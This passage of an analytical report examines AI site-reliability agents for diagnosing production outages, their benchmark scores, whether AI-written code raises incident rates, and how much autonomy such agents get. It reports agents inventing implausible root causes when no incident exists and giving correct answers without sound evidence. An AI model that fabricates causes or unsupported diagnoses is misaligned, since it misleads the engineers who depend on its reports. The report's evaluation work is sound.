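| Incident-Arena | 20 | Shop, business software, chat service | Working and safe repair | 64% (best of ten agents) | Fu and colleagues |

The spread from 21 to 89 percent depends on the questions as much as on the agents. RCAtlas requires agents to name only the faulty component and leaves out cases with several separate faults. OpenRCA 2.0 includes such cases and gives no credit for partial answers. A vendor could accurately quote either 76 or 21 percent for the same agents on the same 500 failures.

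Averages across systems hide further differences. Gopal and Krishnan found that OpenRCA's standard agent, using GPT-5.2, solved 29 percent of the telecoms cases but only 11 percent of those from one of the two online market installations. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) examined 11 systems from three benchmark families and warned engineers against treating the overall winner as a recommendation for their own system.

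DBA-Bench, a set of 106 database tasks, is one of the few benchmarks that compare agents with people. According to Fu and colleagues, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of its scenarios, while the best automated system repaired 17.9 percent. These figures measure repair as well as diagnosis. Fu and colleagues also cite R2Act, which found that between 39.5 and 62.0 percent of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair.

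### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An agent can name the right service by luck, or because the faulty service is also the one that fails most visibly. Fang and colleagues could test for this because they had recorded the route each fault took as it spread. The average agent named a faulty service in 76.0 percent of cases but connected it to the symptom by a verified route in only 61.5 percent, so roughly one in five of its correct answers lacked a sound explanation.

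The gap is wider on Cloud-OpsBench, where Fu and colleagues report that agents had an accuracy of 0.76 but gathered the evidence needed to establish the cause at a rate of only 0.38. Coding agents have the same weakness. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study in which up to 23.2 percent of a model's successful fixes came from chaotic or unverified work.

This matters because an on-call engineer can't look up the correct answer and has to judge the diagnosis by its evidence. The engineer may reject a correct diagnosis if the explanation is bad. If engineers learn to accept bad explanations because the answers are usually right, they will also accept wrong answers. Traversal's reports link to the original records, which makes checking easier, but a linked log line can be genuine and still not support the conclusion.

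Some benchmarks also test whether an agent will report finding nothing. ORCA-bench contains 884 tasks with an incident and 195 without one. According to Fu and colleagues, the weakest model invented an implausible root cause in 40 percent of its reports.

### How investigations go wrong

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, ran all 335 OpenRCA cases on five models and examined the 1,675 investigations. The agent had two parts, one that directed the investigation and another that wrote code to search the data. An AI system sorted the failures into types and the researchers checked its work. One investigation could contain several kinds of mistake:

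- In 71.2 percent of investigations, the agent misread the data, usually by giving a coherent account that the numbers did not support.
- In 63.9 percent, it skipped relevant components or measurements. It might examine every processor and never look at the network.
- In 39.9 percent, it took a symptom for the cause, often by stopping at the first abnormal reading.
- In 18.6 percent, it never checked its finding against another source of data.

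In the retailer's incident, an agent would make the second mistake if it examined every service but never opened the list of releases. It would make the third if it blamed the identity service because that service's requests were timing out.

Kim and colleagues then tried to correct these problems with better instructions. In one test, they told Claude Sonnet 4 to form a hypothesis for each type of measurement. It searched more widely but misread what it found about as often as before. In a separate test, they described the common mistakes and told it to avoid them. It acknowledged the warnings but still made the same mistakes. Sharing code and error messages between the agent's two parts worked better, although the gains were tiny in absolute terms. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from one fully correct answer to three in 41 bank cases.

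Newer models still have trouble interpreting evidence. In its 66 failures on CTBench, Codex often ran sensible commands and saw useful results, then chose the wrong mechanism, blamed the wrong device or left out one of several causes. Poor tool use was not the main problem. Agents on *Cloud-OpsBench* sometimes confirmed that services could reach one another but did not move on to the next likely explanation, such as a routing error.

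Agents can also investigate too much. When ITBench-AA launched, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps per task and scored 46 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30 percent. According to Artificial Analysis and IBM, models that kept searching tended to list symptoms as causes. Traversal's agents also search broadly, so they face the same problem of false candidates.

One RCAtlas case shows how a method's design can make it miss the cause. A configuration fault left a demonstration shop's inventory service with no running program behind it, so the shopping cart could not connect to it. The inventory service recorded no errors because requests had stopped reaching it. NSigma gives high scores only to metrics that rise, so it ranked inventory's falling request count second to last among 373 measurements. An agent called mABC followed the chain of calls from the first alert,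 inspected only the calls that each service received, and stopped at the cart. Another, FoA, followed a written procedure with no step for reading logs and also named the cart as the cause.

The answer was in the cart's log, where the line "Connection refused (inventory:9090)" appeared 43 times before the fault and 609 times during it. Codex found the answer, as did both a simple agent that could write its own database queries and a model that made a single attempt using a prepared summary of the data.

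### Does the model matter more than the map?

Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* argues that "Progress in RCA will come less from ever-larger models" than from systems that represent causes, dependencies and timing explicitly. Traversal has bet on this approach with its map. Several experiments bear on this claim, but none tests Traversal's map.

Anthropic's three results came from the same agent program, so better models account for the rise from 12.9 to 34.9 percent. In their own earlier tests, Kim and colleagues saw the same mistakes in five models that shared one agent design, and they blamed the design. The rise undercuts that conclusion because it came with the design unchanged.

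Bi and colleagues compared models and agent designs on the same 90 cases. With GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, the best purpose-built diagnostic agents were right 54.4 percent of the time. Codex, which has no special procedure for diagnosing failures, scored 68.9 percent with the same model and 87.0 percent with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. Giving the models more time to reason added only two to four points.

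The stronger model was also more consistent. When Bi and colleagues ran each case three times on Luna, their two multi-step agents solved about a third of the cases in some attempts but not in others. On Sol, the share fell to 7 or 8 percent. Consistency matters in an outage because an engineer will normally see only one answer.

All five purpose-built agents did worse than all three simple ones on every model that ran both, though one of the gaps on Luna was too small to be conclusive. That weakens the case for any company that sells a hand-built investigation procedure. Every method, including Codex, started with a small, accurate map of the system's components and the connections between them, so the results aren't evidence against using a map. The experiment shows that a capable model used the map better when it could choose its own route, while the agent that had to follow the call chain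 missed the inventory service.

The best evidence for Traversal's side is that knowledge of a particular system helps agents find faults in it. Gopal and Krishnan gave GPT-5.2 the same prepared evidence in every test and changed only the guidance. Without any rules for telling faults apart, it solved 11 of 78 cases on one installation of the online market. They then took 70 failures from the market's other, nearly identical installation, gave an AI agent the correct answers and had it work backwards to the evidence that should have led there. The resulting rules raised the number of solved cases to 28. Rules that a model wrote from only the names of the faults and measurements, without seeing any data, raised it to 15. RCAFlow depended on its knowledge base to a similar degree, and its score fell from about 39 percent to 12 without it.

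This resembles the layer of the Production World Model that stores findings from past investigations. It suggests that Traversal's product could improve at a company that records the true cause of each incident, and that a new customer without such records would benefit less. But rivals can collect the same knowledge. The rules in Gopal and Krishnan's experiment were a text document that any model could read.

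The experiment's original instructions included a rule to favour the component that became abnormal first, on the reasonable assumption that causes precede symptoms. Removing that rule raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 19, though the difference is not statistically conclusive. A likely reason for the increase is that the recordings contain many faults close together, so the earliest abnormal reading often came from the previous failure. Traversal's engine relies on a similar check and could have the same problem, since a busy bank may have several minor failures in progress when a serious one begins.

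A dependency map alone has helped little in these tests, and the map-based methods in Pham's comparison scored low. No public experiment has tested the same strong model on the same data with and without a map in a system of thousands of services, which is where Traversal says its map matters most. For now, the evidence supports investing in better models and in knowledge of the system, but it doesn't show how much Traversal's map helps.

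The choice of model also matters to Traversal's customers, because they can supply their own. Some companies will want an open model that they can host themselves, and *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) tests only open models for this reason. When ITBench-AA launched, the open Gemma 4 31B scored 37 percent and cost 14 cents a task, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47 percent and cost $5.38. Changing only the model could therefore raise or lower a customer's accuracy by ten points, at least on this test.

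### How realistic are the tests?

Most of these systems are far smaller than a bank's. A half-hour OpenRCA window contains about two gigabytes of data, according to Gopal and Krishnan. Traversal says large companies produce petabytes a day. Even one petabyte a day is about 21 terabytes per half-hour, which is 10,000 times as much as in the OpenRCA window and too much for an agent to scan in full. The typical RCAtlas case has the equivalent of 29 candidates for the root cause, while the crypto exchange in Traversal's case study has nearly 1,500 services. Accuracy will probably fall as the number of candidates grows, but nobody has published a test that shows how fast.

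The questions also contain help that an engineer wouldn't get. OpenRCA gives the agent the half-hour in which the failure occurred, the number of failures and a list of every possible component and reason. For the bank there are 14 components and 8 reasons, so the agent chooses among 112 combinations. In a real incident, engineers often have to work out first when the trouble began and whether two alerts belong to the same failure.

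On the other hand, OpenRCA lacks some of the most useful evidence. Traversal points out that it has no record of releases, configuration changes or feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on and off). This is a fair criticism, and it also means that an answer marked correct may not identify the root cause. If the retailer's slow query were an OpenRCA case, the label might be "database, high load", and an agent would earn full marks without finding the release.

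None of the tests can account for knowledge that exists only in people's heads. Demonstration applications are easier to diagnose than a real company's systems because they have no forgotten nightly job that only a retired engineer understood, but harder because the agent has no colleague to ask.

*SREGym* notes that agents also can't probe recorded data the way engineers probe a live system, for instance by sending a test request and watching what happens. This limit matters less for Traversal, whose product is read-only by default.

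### Wrong labels and easy cases

Some questions may have no discoverable answer. Traversal gives three examples from OpenRCA's bank cases. In one, the official cause is high memory use in a database, but memory stood at about 98 percent before, during and after the supposed fault. In another, 13 components behave abnormally, and the one officially at fault is less abnormal than many of the others. In the third, two components show almost identical patterns, but only one is the right answer.

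Three flawed cases out of 335 don't discredit a benchmark, and Traversal had a reason to look for them, but independent screening suggests that such cases are fairly common. Of the 542 cases that Bi and colleagues checked from eight datasets, 56 contained no evidence of the fault and 69 showed disturbances before it, which make normal behaviour hard to establish. If a tenth of OpenRCA's cases were impossible, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the rest would rise from 34.9 to about 39 percent, and most of its failures would remain.

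Other test cases are too easy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) argues that popular benchmarks oversimplify how faults spread and may therefore exaggerate how well methods work. Its researchers inserted 9,152 faults into a test system and kept only 1,430 as valid failures. Anthropic also calls OpenRCA a "simplified proxy" because it does little to test reasoning across long chains of services. OpenRCA 2.0 was partly a response to such criticism. The longest path a fault takes in each case averages about 3.5 services and never exceeds nine, according to its dataset card, *OpenRCA2 v1* (2026).

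### Tests by operators, and Traversal's missing score

Companies that run large systems could avoid most of these problems by testing agents on their own incidents, but they have published little. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) describes a Microsoft study in which GPT models produced plausible causes and repairs for the company's own cloud incidents, though plausibility is a much lower standard than correctness. *Building AI Agents That Actually Troubleshoot* describes an engineer's test of an in-house agent on 16 real incident scenarios and concludes that agents form hypotheses well but lose track during long investigations. Sixteen scenarios are too few for a reliable accuracy figure, but the difficulty with long investigations matches what Kim and colleagues found.

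Traversal is well placed to add to this evidence. Its post about OpenRCA discusses individual cases in the dataset, so its engineers evidently had the data, but the post gives no score for the product. Traversal's own ORCA-Bench is apparently the benchmark on which Fu and colleagues report invented causes. The benchmark's results for general-purpose models are useful, but they don't show whether Traversal's product does better.

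Traversal's objections to OpenRCA explain why a low score there might be misleading, but not why there is no score at all. If the map and the causal checks help as much as Traversal says, its product should have some advantage over Codex running on the same model, even in a small system. Traversal could publish that comparison without customers' permission, because recorded benchmarks contain no customer data.

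## Does AI-written code make software fail more often?

Traversal's pitch to investors depends on both the accuracy of its agents and growing demand for them. According to Dina, the company argues that AI is writing code faster than people can keep it running. Agarwal told Forbes that the new software systems "break in fundamentally new ways". If he is right, demand should grow as companies use more coding agents.

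Mullick relays two examples of these new ways to fail from the Forbes interview. An AI system can appear to work normally while its model drifts into behaviour that nobody intended. This problem is fairly new, but it affects products that contain an AI model, whoever wrote their code. An update can also pass its tests and then fail in a situation the developers didn't foresee. This is how the retailer's slow query got into production, and engineers were making such mistakes long before AI could write code.

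The rest of the argument combines three claims: that AI sends more changes into production, that each change is riskier, and that failures are harder to diagnose because fewer people understand the code. The first two multiply:

incidents caused by changes = number of changes × share of changes that cause an incident

| Invented example | Changes a month | Share causing an incident | Incidents a month |
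|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Twice the changes, same risk | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Twice the changes, half the risk | 2,000 | 2.5% | 50 |
| Twice the changes, slightly more risk | 2,000 | 6% | 120 |

A company could therefore have more incidents even if AI made each change somewhat safer. The third claim is about how long incidents last. If the number of incidents doubles and each takes 25 percent longer to resolve, total downtime rises to two and a half times its previous level.

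### How many more changes reach production?

The most detailed evidence from inside a company comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026). (Shyam Agarwal is at Carnegie Mellon University and is not Traversal's chief executive.) They studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief, in June 2025, set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew 3.1-fold because it also had more active developers. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of new code increased even faster.

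To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools, relative to colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold by April 2026. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact figure is uncertain. He and colleagues also consider the company close to a best case. Adoption raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the 12 percent figure is not statistically significant. A bank with decades-old software may see a smaller increase.

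Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that most of the extra code does not turn into extra releases. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. For developers who adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, the effects were:

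| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The researchers attribute the decline down the table to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, with zero meaning not at all. At any value below one, even unlimited free code would increase releases by only a limited amount.

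A release on GitHub is a numbered version that a project packages for its users. A company that runs a website can put each merged pull request into production within hours without making a release, so the 30 percent increase in releases may understate how much more often the businesses that buy Traversal's product ship code. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use. Its figures of 2.5 times the pull requests and 1.3 times the releases suggest that each release contains almost twice as many changes, which gives engineers more changes to check when a release fails.

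Company data also shows that results vary widely between teams. CircleCI's *The new reality of software delivery* (2026) analyses 28 million runs of the automated pipelines that test and deliver code, and reports that teams are writing much more code while fewer changes reach production. The average team's activity rose by 59 percent in a year, but daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* notes that the top 5 percent of teams account for most of the gain. The median team's work on new features grew by 15 percent. CircleCI sells these pipelines, so it benefits if companies think their delivery process is too slow.

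GitHub is on pace for 14 times more commits this year, according to figures from its chief operating officer in The Next Web's *CodeRabbit raised $143m to read the code AI wrote*. But many commits belong to hobby projects or stay in a developer's drafts, and an agent may make a dozen commits for one pull request.

The first claim is therefore true of some companies and barely true of many others. Human review is the main thing holding changes back. The company that He and colleagues studied got around this by having AI do much of the reviewing, which could also make each change riskier.

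### Is each change riskier?

At that company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. This is the best evidence that AI-written changes are no worse than others. But reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. If incidents followed the same pattern, each developer would cause 40 percent more of them, even though each change would be less likely to cause one.

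However, reverts are an imperfect measure of incidents. The retailer's engineers undid the faulty release, but they could have corrected the query with a new change or switched off the feature that used it, and neither would count as a revert. If a fault stays hidden for three months, other code may come to depend on the faulty change, and undoing it would break more than it fixed. Teams also often undo changes that never harmed a customer, perhaps because a manager disliked a new button. Counting reverts gives the removal of that button the same weight as the reversal of a change that stopped every payment. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss defects and incidents, and conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse.

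Bug fixes at the company are more worrying because they grew 2.6-fold per developer, faster than pull requests as a whole. AI may have introduced more bugs, or developers may have used it to clear a backlog of old ones. The researchers found that in the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This test would miss bugs that took longer to appear or that somebody else fixed.

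*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) reports similar results for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. It compares projects before and after they adopted AI, allowing for existing trends, and finds no robust increase in bug reports and fixes. Bug fixes made up a larger share of the work, but apparently because projects made fewer commits overall. Automated test results did not clearly change either.

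Surveys are less reassuring. Google's DORA research programme surveys software professionals every year, and its 2025 report found that teams that use more AI have less stable software delivery, as Google Cloud (2025) summarises it. DORA judges stability mainly by two measures of deployments, which put changes into production (RedMonk, 2025). The change failure rate is the share of deployments that fail, and the rework rate is the share that are unplanned and respond to a problem in production. Because both measures are shares, a larger number of changes would not by itself worsen them.

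DORA's finding is a correlation between survey answers. DORA's *Survey Questions* has people rate how much they relied on AI over the past three months, from "Not at all" to "A great deal". An impossible deadline could lead a team both to use more AI and to skip more tests, so its software might fail more often even if AI had no effect. Google Cloud's explanation is that faster work exposes existing weaknesses, such as poor automated testing. It adds that teams whose systems have few dependencies on one another benefit from AI, while those with tightly connected systems gain little or nothing. Traversal's typical customer, a big company with thousands of connected services, is more like the second group.

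The effect may also be small. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about a DORA report on the financial return from AI, says that the change failure rate in the report's model rises from 5 to 6 percent after adoption. The invented example above uses the same rates in its first and last rows. Most of the added incidents there come from doubling the number of changes, which adds 50 a month, while the higher failure rate adds 20.

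The most alarming figure is a 242.7 percent rise in incidents per pull request, reported by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* takes the figure from the company's 2026 data on 22,000 developers and says the probability of an incident for each merged change has "more than tripled". The full report, *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash*, makes the same claim in a heading, but the text below corrects this, saying "This is a ratio, not a probability". One pull request can be linked to several incidents, and some incidents have nothing to do with a pull request, so repeated outages at a cloud provider can raise the ratio even if the code is no worse.

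Faros's pull requests also grew by 51 percent in size, so incidents per line of code rose about 2.3-fold rather than 3.4-fold. A bigger problem is that *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* gives the same 242 percent figure, probably from Faros, alongside a rise of nearly 60 percent in monthly incidents. If both were totals for the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, but Faros says output rose. The ratio may be an average across teams, which a few teams with many incidents and very few pull requests can greatly inflate. A 60 percent rise in incidents would still be serious, and it is much more plausible than a tripling of risk.

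These studies cover weeks or months, while some kinds of damage build up over years. Earlier research cited by He and colleagues found that the coding tool Cursor made open-source projects more complex over time, and that developers rewrite agent-written code more often. On balance, the evidence fits a small increase in the risk of each change, or none, but does not support a large increase.

### Do fewer people understand the code?

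Sequoia Capital, one of Traversal's investors, describes the problem as debugging systems whose original code humans didn't write. Strong evidence indicates that people are reading less of the new code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that at least one other person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The total number of pull requests had tripled, so the number that no colleague reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

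Organisations that build AI show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The share for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of the early 2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46 percent for the others. Part of this fall may come from longer changes, which lower the rate even if reviewers leave the same number of comments on each pull request.

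AI-written code may get less scrutiny when it comes from people who know the project least. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review, and that 67.5 percent came from people who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from developers with little ownership than when they came from core members. The reverse was true of changes that people wrote without AI.

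When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, however, the AI-written ones were as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9 percent more comments, and took about 20 percent longer to merge after review began. Reviewers evidently do look at AI-written code when they have time, but there is now too much new code of every kind for them to review it all.

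None of this research measures how long it takes to diagnose a failure. Review is an indirect measure of understanding, since a colleague who approved a change may remember nothing about it when it fails months later. The person on call often didn't write the faulty code. In the retailer's incident, the database team had never seen the accounts team's query, and it would have been just as puzzling if AI had written it. Engineers can ask the author of a human-written change what it was for, but they can also ask a coding agent to explain the code, which may help more if the author has left the company.

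He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that comes closest to testing the third claim directly. Developers took over code that others had written with AI's help, and the researchers found no sign that it was harder to maintain. But extending a program at leisure is different from finding a fault during an outage, so the claim remains plausible but unproven. A company could easily test it by recording whether AI wrote the change behind each incident and comparing how long the diagnoses took.

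### Outages that companies blame on AI

Splunk published a survey in 2026 of 2,000 executives at very large companies. According to Splunk's *The Hidden Costs of Downtime* (2026), every technology leader in the survey said that their company had suffered some AI-related downtime. Unanimity on this scale suggests that the question was very broad. The executives could choose from five causes:

- incorrect automation by AI (50 percent)
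- model drift (50 percent)
- bugs from building AI into production systems (29 percent)
- attacks on AI systems (26 percent)
- slow responses from AI models (21 percent)

AI-written code isn't on the list. An outage caused by a coding agent's bug in a checkout service would fit best under "software failure", which the survey treats as an ordinary cause of downtime. The list's first category probably includes agents taking wrong actions on live systems, which is a separate danger from writing faulty code. The survey therefore can't support a claim about AI-written code, though it gives some support to Agarwal's point about model drift.

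Sonar, which sells a code-checking tool called SonarQube, asked 1,149 developers about AI-written code in October 2025. According to its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), SonarQube users are 44 percent less likely to experience outages caused by AI-generated code. Some developers evidently blame outages on such code, but the difference between users and non-users may have little to do with SonarQube, because careful teams are more likely to buy a checking tool.

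The choice of root cause depends partly on how far back people look, so commercial interests can influence it. If AI had written the retailer's slow query, a company selling reliability tools would have a reason to blame the AI, while a company selling coding tools would have a reason to blame the retailer's testing.

Even if everyone agreed on what caused one outage, that would not show that AI had raised the risk, since a person might have written the same query. To show that, a company would need to compare how often AI-written and human-written changes fail when they are similar in kind and difficulty, because developers may give AI the routine changes and keep the dangerous ones for themselves.

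### Failures that no single change explains

Agarwal argues that code is only part of the problem. He discussed this on a podcast in June 2026, and the summary in Stack Overflow's *Code isn’t the only thing causing your production failures* (2026) attributes production failures to interactions between systems rather than code alone. Splunk's survey results are broadly consistent with this. The two most common causes of downtime are human error in IT operations and in security work, followed by software failures such as bugs, and then failures of outside software suppliers and public clouds. The categories overlap because Splunk counts some coding mistakes as human error.

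This argument supports Traversal's case for a product that searches beyond the code, but it weakens the claim that AI-written code will cause far more outages. If 40 of a company's 100 yearly incidents start with a code change, doubling the number of changes at the same risk per change adds 40 incidents, which raises the total by 40 percent rather than doubling it.

The stronger claim could still hold if failures come from interactions between changes, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of changes. The retailer's 31 releases in a day make 465 possible pairs, and 62 releases would make 1,891, about four times as many. Most pairs don't interact, and good engineers design systems to keep it that way. But in a tightly connected system, harmful combinations could also grow faster than the number of changes, which would fit Google Cloud's finding that such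 systems benefit least from AI. No study cited here has counted incidents caused by two changes in combination, so this is still a hypothesis.

### Where do the 42 percent and the $600 billion come from?

Traversal cited two outside statistics in its funding announcement to show the size of the problem. As TrustList reports them, 42 percent of developers now use AI to write most of their code, and unplanned outages cost the Global 2000, Forbes's list of the world's largest companies, $600 billion in 2026.

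The closest match for Traversal's first figure is Sonar's survey, which reports that AI accounts for 42 percent of the code developers commit. That doesn't show how many developers use AI for most of their code. If every developer used it for exactly 42 percent of their work, nobody would be using it for most of their code. Traversal may have taken its number from a different survey. If it did use Sonar's, it misquoted the result, and the data was already a year old. The real share varies widely between companies. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90 percent of pull requests carried an AI label by April 2026, while *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* could trace AI's involvement in 17 percent by the end of its study period.

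The $600 billion comes from Splunk's survey, which the consultancy Oxford Economics carried out. Oxford Economics asked executives in technology, finance and marketing what downtime cost their companies and divided each answer by the company's revenue. It then applied the median for each country to the 2025 revenue of every Global 2000 company there. The total therefore rests on executives' own estimates, and it covers much more than outages because Splunk counts any slowness in a critical system as downtime. At Splunk's figure of $15,000 a minute, the average company's $300 million a year equals about 333 hours of downtime, more than four times the 77 hours of serious outages that New Relic reports for its median company.

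Much of the cost of downtime also has little to do with faulty code. Cyberattacks and other security problems account for 32 percent of the incidents, and the costs include ransoms. Oxford Economics' *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026) describes the study as covering downtime "triggered by cybersecurity incidents", although Splunk's report includes other kinds.

In June 2025, Traversal was quoting $400 billion a year. That matches the 2024 edition of Splunk's *The Hidden Costs of Downtime*, so the estimate rose by half in two years, just as coding agents were spreading. The breakdown in the 2026 report shows where the increase came from:

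| Average yearly cost per company | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $49 million | $95 million |
| Regulatory fines | $22 million | $51 million |
| Ransomware and other extortion payments | $19 million | $54 million |
| Everything else | $111 million | $106 million |
| Total | $201 million | $306 million |

Fines and payments to criminals account for $64 million of the $105 million increase. A tool that finds slow database queries could do little to reduce either. Lost revenue nearly doubled, and more frequent or longer outages could explain some of that. But only 31 percent of the technology leaders said downtime had become more frequent, while 59 percent said it had stayed the same and 10 percent said it had decreased. If AI-written code had already caused a general surge in outages at these companies, more of the leaders should have noticed.

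## How much should these agents be allowed to change?

A company that buys an AI SRE has to decide what the agent may do once it has found a cause. There are four broad options, shown here with the retailer's slow query:

- Read only. The agent gathers logs, traces and release records, and an engineer draws the conclusions.
- Recommend. The agent advises undoing the accounts team's release, and an engineer does it.
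- Act after approval. The agent prepares the reversal, and an engineer clicks a button to run it.
- Act alone. The agent undoes the release, and the engineer hears about it afterwards.

Traversal's Workers only make recommendations. According to Traversal, they never change a customer's alert settings or take destructive action. Even so, Traversal acknowledges in its launch post for the Workers that a mistimed message during a serious incident can mislead engineers and lengthen the outage. Engineers can ignore bad advice, but they may not get a chance to check an automatic change before it takes effect.

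### Traversal's six levels

Like the makers of self-driving cars, Traversal describes progress in levels. Traversal's *Introducing Self-Driving Production* defines six:

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Displays data on dashboards | Everything else, often in war rooms |
| L1 | Follows fixed rules for familiar failures | Take over when something new happens |
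| L2 | Summarises logs and writes queries | Direct the investigation |
| L3 | Investigates within one area, such as Kubernetes | Handle failures that cross areas |
| L4 | Investigates all of production | Make the critical decisions |
| L5 | Also repairs failures, checks the repairs and prevents new failures | Read a summary in the morning |

Traversal says it operates at L4 for customers and at L5 on its own systems. It places most rivals at L2 and claims to be the only AI SRE platform at L4, but gives no comparison to support this.

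Most of this scale measures how widely an agent can investigate, and broad permission to make repairs comes only at L5. Google uses a different scale for its own reliability teams, described in *AI in SRE* by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues. Its levels, from L0 to L4, depend on whether a person or a machine does each job: monitoring, investigating, approving changes, carrying them out and managing multi-step repairs. A product that investigates unaided but leaves approval and repair to people is only at L1. Traversal's Workers are therefore at L4 on the first scale but L1 on Google's, so a buyer who hears "L4" could easily overestimate what they do.

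Traversal's claim to run at L5 internally is also doubtful. In a caption in its post, Traversal describes a fix that went from alert to production "with no engineer in the loop", but later in the post it writes that "Engineers still review every PR". Its fact sheet puts engineer review at stage 4 of adoption, one stage before full self-driving. The review is sensible, but it means the system needs approval before it acts. Traversal's *Self-Driving Production* defines L5 more cautiously as autonomy "within bounded policy", and a rule that an engineer must review every change might count as such a policy.

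### What can the repair loop miss?

Traversal calls the process on its own systems a closed loop, because the software that finds a problem also checks the repair. At the retailer, it would work like this:

1. Detect. An agent that watches every alert notices that payments are failing.
2. Diagnose. The Causal Search Engine traces the failures to the accounts team's release. Traversal opens a ticket only if the diagnosis leads to a specific fix.
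3. Fix. A coding agent receives the diagnosis and the evidence, rewrites the query, runs the tests and submits the change for review. The change then goes into production.
4. Verify. Traversal compares production with its normal readings. If they match, the loop ends. If the fix has caused a new problem, the loop starts again.

The tests in step 3 would be little help here. The test database is so small that the slow original query passed, and an equally slow rewrite would pass too, so the check in production matters most.

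Normal readings after a repair are a good sign, but a bad repair can also produce them. A database that has lost half its customer records may answer queries faster than before. If an agent gets payments moving again by switching off a fraud check, the losses may not appear for weeks. Restarting a program that slowly uses up memory brings every reading back to normal until the memory fills again. A repair made at three in the morning has been tested only on overnight traffic.

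Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that ordinary telemetry mostly catches known kinds of failure and doesn't always capture what customers experience. Google therefore also uses a tool called Detectr to search support requests, forums and social media for complaints. Detectr has been the main source of warning for many outages. Even so, Google's repair agent, AI Operator, waits a set time and finishes if the alert has cleared.

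Traversal also uses the same map to diagnose a failure and to verify the repair. If a service is missing from the map, Traversal may not detect that the repair has broken it. Google tries to avoid such shared blind spots in software development by having one agent write code and others write its tests or review it. For the retailer, a better check would also place a test order, compare the number of customer records before and after, and repeat the measurements at the next busy hour.

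### One click at Cloudways

Cloudways, a web-hosting company whose Copilot runs on Traversal's software, offers an example of an agent acting after approval. At 2:07 one afternoon, a customer's WordPress site began to slow down, and some visitors saw errors. According to Traversal, the investigation began at 2:08 and by 2:10 had found a group of internet addresses flooding the site with requests. At 2:12, Copilot proposed blocking them and restarting the affected services. A user clicked to approve, and the incident was over at 2:13. Cloudways' support staff would normally have needed 60 to 90 minutes.

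Traversal says its software handled this "autonomously", but a person made the decision. The click took about one of the six minutes, so letting the software act alone would have saved very little time. But at three in the morning, the site might have stayed slow until somebody woke up to click.

The repair was also low-risk. Cloudways can unblock an IP address quickly, and a restart usually causes only a short interruption. But a block can shut out real visitors, because people in one office or on one mobile network often share an address. The site's owner is also more likely than Copilot to distinguish an attack from a surge in traffic caused by a successful advertisement.

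Traversal added the one-click repairs because customers asked for a way to apply fixes automatically. But Khan, the DigitalOcean engineering director, told webhosting.today (2026) that customers don't always apply a fix immediately, because they want to check it or don't yet trust it. Some customers want Copilot to fix common problems without asking, while others specifically don't. Khan expects to automate more repeatable repairs, within set limits.

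### When does acting alone pay?

Suppose that a correct automatic fix saves 30 minutes of downtime and a wrong one costs 60. If p is the probability that the fix is correct, acting alone pays when:

30 × p > 60 × (1 − p), which means p > 2/3

Letting an agent make fixes saves time on average only if p, the probability that a fix is correct, is greater than C / (B + C), where B is the time a correct fix saves and C is the time a wrong one adds. An agent that was right 82 percent of the time, the rate Traversal reports for its Fortune 100 financial customer, would save about 14 minutes per incident on average. An agent that was right a third of the time, the rate of exact answers at the crypto exchange, would lose 30 minutes.

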